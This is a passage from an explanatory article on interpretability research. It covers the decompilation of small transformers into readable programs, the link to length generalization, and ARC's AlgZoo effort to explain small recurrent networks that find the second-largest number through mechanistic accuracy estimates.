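At each stage, every candidate for removal has a gate. Training adjusts the gates to keep the output probabilities close to the original network's while leaving as few gates open as possible. When a connection's gate closes, a learned constant replaces what the connection carried. This constant is the same at every position and for every input, so it carries no information about the input. Where possible, the researchers also replace an MLP that reads several variables with new MLPs that read one each.

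They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, which are simple operations from a fixed library, such as "the same symbol", "one position back" and "set the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0". A primitive stays if the match accuracy remains high enough. When no primitive fits a table, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. This training uses the correct answers to the task, not the network's answers, so it can correct the network's mistakes.

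Primitives replaced 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP functions in the published programs. The method finds a program's structure automatically, but people still have to interpret most of the operations.

A network counts as decompiled if at least one pruned program reaches 90% match accuracy on inputs of up to 150 symbols, and the researchers choose the shortest such program. They apply this threshold before adding primitives, and two of the 22 published programs fall below it in their final form. One of the two programs for counting upwards has a match accuracy of 86%, and one that finds the majority in three interleaved bit strings has 80%.

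### Sorting by finding the next larger number

The sorting network has one layer and one head. It reads a list of different numbers and writes them in ascending order, one at a time. The extracted program is:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

`(a)` is a learned table that no primitive could replace. Its scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and fall for numbers further above it. For the separator, the smallest number has the highest score. The third line hardens the result by keeping only the number with the largest share of attention. If attention is spread widely, the line outputs the end marker instead.

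For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the program runs as follows:

| Current symbol | Larger numbers in the list | Most attention goes to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | All four | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | None | No single number | End marker |

Each output becomes the next current symbol. The numbers already written don't interfere, because none of them is larger than the current one. In idealised Python, the procedure is:

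```python
def sort_list(numbers):
    current, output = -1, []   # -1 stands for the separator
    while True:
        larger = [n for n in numbers if n > current]
        if not larger:
            return output
        current = min(larger)
        output.append(current)
```

The rule doesn't mention positions, so it works for lists of any length, unlike the sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined.

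The Python version always sorts correctly, but the extracted program is right on only 90% of lists and matches the network on 90%. The network is right on 97.8% of inputs of up to 50 symbols and on nearly all longer ones. Doing better on longer inputs is unusual, and the attention table may explain it. The numbers range up to about 150, so a short list has large gaps between neighbours. If the next number is far above the current one, its score may be too low to stand out, and the network may end the list too early.

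### Counting upwards

In the counting task, the network reads two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and writes 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and an end marker. The program for a one-layer network adds up scores from three sources:

- A projection table maps every number to the next one, so 12 gives a high score to 13.
- At the separator, where there is no current number to increase, a head attends to the smaller input and copies it to the output.
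- At each later number, a head looks for a larger number in the sequence. When it finds none, an MLP gives a high score to the end marker.

This program matches the network on 92% of inputs. It generalizes to longer counts than those in training, but not to new numbers. The table has a separate entry for each number, and the program has no rule for adding 1 to a number that isn't in the table.

### Copying by looking up what came next

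To copy a list with no repeated symbols, the program uses the same two-head look-up as Friedman and colleagues' program for sequences such as a1b2b2a. Researchers have also found this mechanism, called an induction head, in large language models.

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6. A rule for the markers makes the program begin with 14. It then looks for a position right after 14, finds 23, and writes it. It finds 6 after 23 in the same way. Nothing in the list follows 6, so a fixed bias toward the end marker makes the program write that marker last.

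Primitives replaced every operation in this program. The program and the network both get almost all lists right, but the program's reported match accuracy is only 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the program and the network must agree whenever both are right. The paper does not explain the difference.

The method fails for lists with repeated symbols, because a symbol may have several successors. If symbols repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols don't, a program can match the last two symbols instead of one. Huang and colleagues found two ways of doing this in a single training run. At step 3,300, the network scored the match for each of the two symbols separately and added the scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined each run of three symbols into one variable, with a separate entry for every possible combination. Both versions copied almost perfectly, so a network's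 algorithm can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same.

### Brackets nested to depth four

Another network reads a string of opening brackets (written a) and closing brackets (written b) that may be nested at most four deep. After each symbol, it must list everything that could come next. The extracted program has one head with equal weights and one MLP:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
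new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The variable `a1` holds the shares of a, b and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share tells the MLP how much one symbol counts for in a string of this length. The MLP then applies three rules:

- Another a may follow if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the start marker's share.
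- A b may follow if a has a larger share than b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

After a, a, b, for example, the shares are 2/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for the start marker. The share for a exceeds the share for b by 1/4, which means one bracket is still open. Another a or b may follow, but the string can't end yet.

No primitive fits this MLP. The researchers inferred the three rules from samples of its inputs and outputs, so the program accurately describes what the MLP computes but not how its neurons compute it.

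The networks for depths two and twelve also count brackets, but they give a and b unequal weights in the average and correct for this later. Their programs are longer, although the depth-two task is simpler.

### Which networks decompiled

Training inputs had at most 50 symbols, and test inputs had up to 150. During training, the researchers shifted the position numbers by random amounts so that the network also learned vectors for positions beyond 50. For each task, they trained networks with many combinations of size and training settings and kept the one that did best on long inputs. They usually counted a network as achieving length generalization if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

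Networks generalized on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and decompiling succeeded for all eight. Networks also generalized on 14 of the 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, and decompiling succeeded for nine of those. Three of these nine programs are nearly trivial. They use no attention, and the one for strings made only of 1s always gives the same answer.

These are the 11 failures:

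| Task or language | Accuracy up to 50 symbols | Accuracy at 101–150 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Copying strings with repeated symbols | Over 99% | 0% |
| Parity of a bit string | 93.9% | 63.2% |
| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0% |
| No odd-length run of 1s followed by an odd-length run of 0s | 100% | 88.3% |
| Even length and an even number of 1s | 98.9% | 21.6% |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 68.1% | 2.3% |
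| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested to depth three | 100% | 100% |
| Number of a's divisible by four | 100% | 100% |
| Repetitions of abab | 100% | 100% |
| Last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | 100% | 100% |

All 11 networks failed at the same step, when the researchers replaced the divisor in layer normalization with a constant. The failure on binary addition is easy to understand, because the network had not learned an addition algorithm that anyone could recover. It gave wrong answers half the time even at the lengths it had trained on.

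For the algorithmic tasks, length generalization predicts whether a network can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues tested 31 networks on these tasks, including other designs and snapshots from earlier in training. Decompilation succeeded for all 13 networks that generalized to longer inputs and for none of the other 18.

The pattern is less exact across random starting weights. The researchers trained ten networks with different starting weights for each of the eight successful tasks:

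| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of a bit string | 10 | 10 |
| Majority in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Counting upwards | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, unique pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copying, unique symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |

At least six of these 80 networks break the rule. Three generalized but did not decompile, and three decompiled without generalizing.

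In these repeated runs, the ten networks for the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all seven decompiled to the same program. A program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step, so networks with different wiring can yield the same program if they follow the same procedure. The programs varied more in other tasks. For example, the seven decompiled networks that copy lists with unique pairs produced four different programs.

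### Does a failure reveal the network or the method?

When their method fails on a network that does not generalize, Huang and colleagues regard the failure as a finding about the network rather than a weakness of the method. They reason that a short program of this kind works on inputs of any length, so a network that breaks down on longer inputs must be doing something else.

Theoretical work supports a link between generalization and short programs. Much of it uses C-RASP, a dialect in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP defines the same functions as C-RASP if its programs round their values, use only certain constants and do not use positions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a regular language (one that a finite state machine can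 recognise). In its experiments, transformers generalized reliably on the languages that C-RASP can express and failed on the others. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), C-RASP is the best known predictor of length generalization, but there is no general way to compute a bound for when generalization should occur.

These results concern what transformers can learn, and a network trained on a task that has a short program may not use that program. The same caution applies to *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026), which introduces automatic methods for checking C-RASP programs and constructing them from examples rather than from a network's weights.

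However, the test itself partly creates the link between generalization and decompilation. A program must match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols. If the network makes errors on inputs longer than 50 symbols, the program has to reproduce them, and they may follow no simple rule. A correct program would then fail the test even if the network used the same procedure on short inputs.

Huang and colleagues checked this by repeating the first stage of pruning using only inputs of up to 50 symbols. They chose six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at those lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. Three of them now passed, so the long inputs had been the obstacle in half the cases. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero after the researchers made layer normalization linear. The programs that work only on short inputs can't explain why the networks fail on longer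 ones, where layer normalization starts to matter.

A snapshot of the network that copies unique symbols better supports the researchers' view. At step 1,400, it was 99.9% accurate on inputs of up to 50 symbols, 99.2% on 51 to 100, and 81.0% on 101 to 150. If the test lengths were spread evenly, a correct copying program would have matched it on about 93% of inputs, enough to pass. The snapshot did not decompile, so its errors on long inputs can't be the whole reason.

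The argument from generalization does not apply to the five languages on which networks were perfect at every tested length but did not decompile. One of the five, where the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, still fits the theory, because C-RASP cannot express it. The researchers suggest that its network was perfect because they did not design especially hard test strings.

The failure on brackets nested to depth three is much harder to explain by the lack of a simple algorithm. Changing one number in the depth-four program would make it solve the task, and the networks for depths two, four and twelve were all decompiled. The depth-twelve network nearly failed too. It fell slightly below the 90% threshold when its normalization was made linear, and rose back above it only in the later stages.

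Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program when a network needs its normalization. They tested whether the networks that failed would become simple if normalization were kept. Most still needed many of their connections, which is some evidence that they are more complicated. But the number of connections is only a rough measure of complexity, because a network can spread a simple calculation over many of them.

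*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers trained on strings with several types of bracket, and shows how normalization could be part of a simple algorithm. Adding a matched pair earlier in a string does not change what may come next, so the two brackets should have no combined effect on the prediction. The paper proves that a class of two-layer networks can predict perfectly at every length only if they meet a balance condition. The ratio of the attention weight on an opening bracket to the weight on its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket the network is reading, which allows the effects of the pair to cancel.

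After this cancellation, only the start marker and the brackets still open contribute to the average. Their contribution shrinks as the string grows, but in the networks that Wen and colleagues analysed, layer normalization scales it back up. This simple procedure works at any length, but replacing the divisor with a constant would break it. The depth-three network may do something similar, but nobody has reported what it does, so its failure doesn't show that it lacks a short algorithm.

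Wen and colleagues also found that many different attention patterns satisfy the balance condition, including equal attention to every position. Their trained networks reached at least 97% accuracy with widely varying patterns, and most of these did not pick out the last unclosed bracket, unlike a textbook algorithm. They conclude that looking at individual heads or weight matrices can be misleading. In the depth-four program, for example, attention is the same for every string of a given length, whatever brackets it contains, because the rules are in the MLP. Decompilation avoids this problem by following information through the whole network.

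They also proved that pruning a large enough random transformer can produce an approximation of any smaller transformer. A search that removes parts of a network could therefore, in principle, create an algorithm that the network never used. But when Huang and colleagues applied the same search to networks of similar size that performed almost perfectly on short inputs, it found no program for three of them, even when programs were judged only on short inputs. If pruning could easily create programs, the search should have succeeded there too.

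## Finding the second-largest number: small networks that remain unexplained

Huang and colleagues' method failed on some transformers that make no mistakes, possibly because the method was unsuited to them. In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of four families of recurrent networks and transformers, each trained on a different algorithmic task. The networks are small enough for a person to read all their weights, but ARC can still explain only the smallest ones.

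ARC has spent the longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For each number x, the network updates its hidden state h, which starts at zero, and after the last number it computes one logit per position:

h ← ReLU(Wh + vx), logits = Uh.

The lists contain independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0. ARC has studied three of these networks closely and built a better version of each by hand:

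| Parameters | Length of list | Hidden numbers | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 16 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

### Explanations that predict accuracy

ARC requires an explanation to provide an estimate of the network's accuracy, which it calls a mechanistic estimate. Unlike an estimate from sampling, it must not rely on the assumption that the network is as accurate on untested inputs as on tested ones.

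ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a function that outputs 0 or 1 for each n-bit string. Suppose its structure gives a rough reason to expect an average output of 0, but the function outputs 1 on all hundred strings that someone tries. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because it would count only the hundred known outputs, with no structural reason to assume the others are similar. If the function does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the method may not estimate 1 until it has that explanation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

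Some mechanistic estimates are worthless. For example, without looking at any weights, one could estimate that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

**Error against compute** compares a mechanistic method with random sampling by mean squared error. If a network's accuracy is p, sampling N lists gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-parameter network, a thousand lists give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points and take about 2.9 million multiplications, so a mechanistic method has to come equally close with the same number of multiplications. ARC conjectures, in its matching sampling principle, that some mechanistic method can always do this if it has suitable advice about the network's structure. A single network is a poor test because an estimate can be close by luck. ARC suggests adding enough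 noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

**Surprise accounting**, the subject of ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is the stricter test and counts coincidences in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2ᵏ adds about k bits. The total is the surprise of all the checks in the explanation plus any surprise the explanation leaves in the network's accuracy. Training selects unusual weights, so some surprise is unavoidable. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. The number of bits of optimization can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

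### The 10-parameter network, region by region

In a list of two numbers, x and y, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC first rescales the two neurons, which changes no output, so that their input weights become +1 and −1. After reading x, the network holds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), one of which is always zero. After reading y, it holds two numbers, which we can call A and B:

- If x is positive, A = ReLU(y − px) and B = ReLU(rx − y).
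- If x is negative, A = ReLU(y − qx) and B = ReLU(sx − y).

Here p, q, r and s are the sizes of the four recurrent weights. In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The difference between the two logits is

D = βB − αA,

where α and β are positive and come from the output weights. The network answers "second position" if D is positive and "first position" if D is negative.

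If all the recurrent weights had size 1 and α and β were both 1, D would equal x − y, and the network would never be wrong. ARC's hand-built version works this way. In the trained network, D has a different formula depending on which neurons are active, and this divides the plane of all pairs (x, y) into six wedges that meet at the origin:

| x | y | Active | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above rx | A | α(px − y) |
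| Positive | Between px and rx | Both | (αp + βr)x − (α + β)y |
| Positive | Below px | B | β(rx − y) |
| Negative | Above sx | A | α(qx − y) |
| Negative | Between qx and sx | Both | (αq + βs)x − (α + β)y |
| Negative | Below qx | B | β(sx − y) |

The network is always correct in the four wedges with one active neuron. In the third row, for example, B is positive, so the network outputs "second position". This is correct because y is below px and p is at most 1, so y is smaller than x.

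Mistakes are possible only in the two wedges where both neurons are active, which contain the line y = x. There the network is exactly right only if the coefficients of x and y are the same size. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. A mismatch of this size turns the boundary between the two answers about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the line y = x. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full turn that the two slivers take up:

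2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured. It takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to be as precise.

### Forty bits of surprise

ARC's tally for this explanation is:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each wedge with one active neuron | 4 |
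| Agreement to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | About 0 |
| **Total** | **About 40** |

Rescaling the neurons works for any weights, so it requires no information about these particular ones. The six formulas can then be worked out from the signs and sizes alone.

ARC considers it plausible that training put about 40 bits of optimization into this network, since it probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming full understanding. But this is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the tally is also debatable. The four comparisons in the third row already follow from the sizes in the second. For example, the coefficients in β(rx − y) are βr and β, and r is at least 1. Leaving out these comparisons would make the total 36. The number of bits counted for each check also depends on prior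 expectations, and there is no standard way to choose them.

ARC acknowledges that checking the wedges one by one is close to brute force, and would not accept the same approach for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the checks would soon involve more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights. The 10-parameter network applies ReLU four times to each list, the 32-parameter network 12 times, and the 432-parameter network 160 times.

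### Symmetries in the 32-parameter network

For lists of three numbers, ARC's researchers used a similar analysis but shortened it with approximate symmetries in the weights. A symmetry can let one calculation cover several regions, which reduces both the computation and the number of surprising checks.

ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to the hand-built version, which gets about one list in 10,000 wrong, compared with one in 67 for the trained network.

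### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

The third network has too many regions to check, even with symmetries. ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning and found five, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. After rescaling, their weights are close to 1, 0 or −1, and they receive almost nothing from the other 11 neurons. With the weights rounded, their update for a new number x is:

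```python
def relu(z):
    return max(0, z)

def update(n1, n2, n4, n6, n7, x):
    return (
        relu(n2 + n4 + n6 - n7 - x),  # new n1
        relu(n2 + n4),                # new n2
        relu(x - n2 - n4),            # new n4
        relu(n2 - x),                 # new n6
        relu(n2 + n4 - x),            # new n7
    )
```

The key to reading this code is the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

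Let m be the sum of neurons 2 and 4 before the update. The update sets neuron 2 to m and neuron 4 to ReLU(x − m) = max(x, m) − m, so their new sum is max(x, m). Since the sum starts at 0, it always equals the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far is negative. Neuron 2 holds this running maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. MIPS could not convert a network trained to output a running maximum, but a person can identify the running maximum in this network from its weights.

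The same identity explains the other three neurons:

- **Neuron 7** computes ReLU(m − x) = max(m, x) − x. This is the largest number so far, including x, minus x.
- **Neuron 6** uses the old neuron 2 in place of m. The old neuron 2 doesn't yet include the number just before x, so neuron 6 holds the largest number apart from that one, minus x.
- **Neuron 1** adds neuron 6 to m and subtracts neuron 7. The old neurons 6 and 7 both contain "minus the previous number", which cancels, and neuron 7's maximum cancels m. What remains is the old neuron 6's maximum, so neuron 1 now holds the largest number apart from the one two places before x, minus x.

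ARC calls a quantity such as the one in neuron 6 or neuron 1 a leave-one-out maximum. For the list 3, 7, 2, 5, the rounded neurons take these values:

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, adding the latest number, 5, gives 7 for neurons 7 and 6 but 5 for neuron 1. Leaving out the number two places back lowers the maximum, so the omitted number must be the largest in the list, and 5 must be the second-largest.

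### What is still missing

ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But the trained network has 16 hidden neurons and the hand-built one has 22, so the two can't correspond neuron for neuron. ARC has not found counterparts in the hand-built network for most of the trained network's neurons.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so their weights can't be interpreted in the same way. They probably perform much of the computation that finds the answer, because the leave-one-out maxima alone do not determine it. For example, the lists 7, 5, 2, 3 and 7, 2, 5, 3 have the same four leave-one-out maxima (5, 7, 7 and 7), but their second-largest numbers are in different positions. Some other part of the hidden state has to encode that position.

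The description also uses rounded weights, and the real ones are only close to 1, 0 and −1. Neuron 1 depends on four other neurons, so it has their errors as well as its own. ARC has not worked out how these errors affect the answers. An estimate of the network's accuracy has to include them, because the network is wrong on about one list in 21 and a description of the ideal algorithm doesn't show which ones.

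ARC has set a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. ARC also provides five more networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, and a good method should work on those too. ARC would regard success as a major breakthrough.

### Attempts by readers

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where ARC also posted AlgZoo. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their input from the previous hidden state depends mainly on the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation overall, but only about 95% for some subsets of the data.

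The result fits ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7. A leave-one-out maximum equals the largest number unless that number is the one omitted, in which case it equals the second-largest. The reader did not examine ten of the neurons or explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. Almost every ablation he tried greatly reduced its accuracy, so it seems to use nearly all of its neurons. When he set all but the two largest numbers in the list to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes must come from interference by the eight smaller numbers.

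With only two numbers left, Keane could describe how the network represents their positions. The hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first.

He also found that the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives. Once the pattern is known, each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so all the later steps combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions has a different matrix. If the largest number comes first, three directions in the hidden state account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the logits. In the reverse order, one direction accounts for 87% to 93%.

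A commenter told Keane that he seemed to be getting close, but asked him to turn his account into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with code that computes the final hidden state from the two largest numbers, and said he wasn't sure it was what had been asked for. His simplification makes the network easier to understand but removes the numbers that cause its errors, and an accuracy estimate has to account for those errors. There is no public sign that ARC has accepted a solution from him or anyone else.

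### Is this too much to ask?

One can object that ARC's standard requires more than recovering an algorithm. For the 10-parameter network, "compare the two numbers and choose the smaller" describes the procedure completely. The fact that two coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 matters only for predicting how often the network fails. Someone who wants to know what the network learned could reasonably stop at the procedure. Under ARC's standard, a short program that matched the network's answer on every tested list would still be insufficient without a mechanistic estimate.

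The standard also doesn't require a readable algorithm. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as long as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate. A method could therefore meet the challenge without anyone learning how the 432-parameter network finds the second-largest number. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

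ARC holds to the standard mainly because it wants to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour in AI systems. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. If researchers know the conditions are independent, they can sample each one separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. Match accuracy can't replace knowledge of this structure, because it is usually measured on a sample, and a program that agrees with a network on a million random inputs may still differ from it on the rare ones that matter.

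ARC also argues that researchers have neglected to fully understand slightly complex networks partly because of confusion about what counts as an explanation. A numerical test at least shows when an explanation falls short. Gross and colleagues' accuracy proofs also provide such a test, but an estimate, unlike a proof, can assume that unrelated errors partly cancel.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for the two smaller networks but matters little for the largest. Nobody has published a program that accounts for most of its 16 neurons, so it remains unexplained even by the looser standard of recovering an algorithm as code.

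ARC's own methods have advanced mostly on other networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports mechanistic estimates that beat sampling on wide MLPs with random weights. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks means, variances, correlations and similar statistics from layer to layer without running the network on particular inputs. Extending it to trained networks is still in progress. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step, which makes complicated structure more likely.

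A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, describes the attempt to identify structure in trained networks and use it to improve estimates. He writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".
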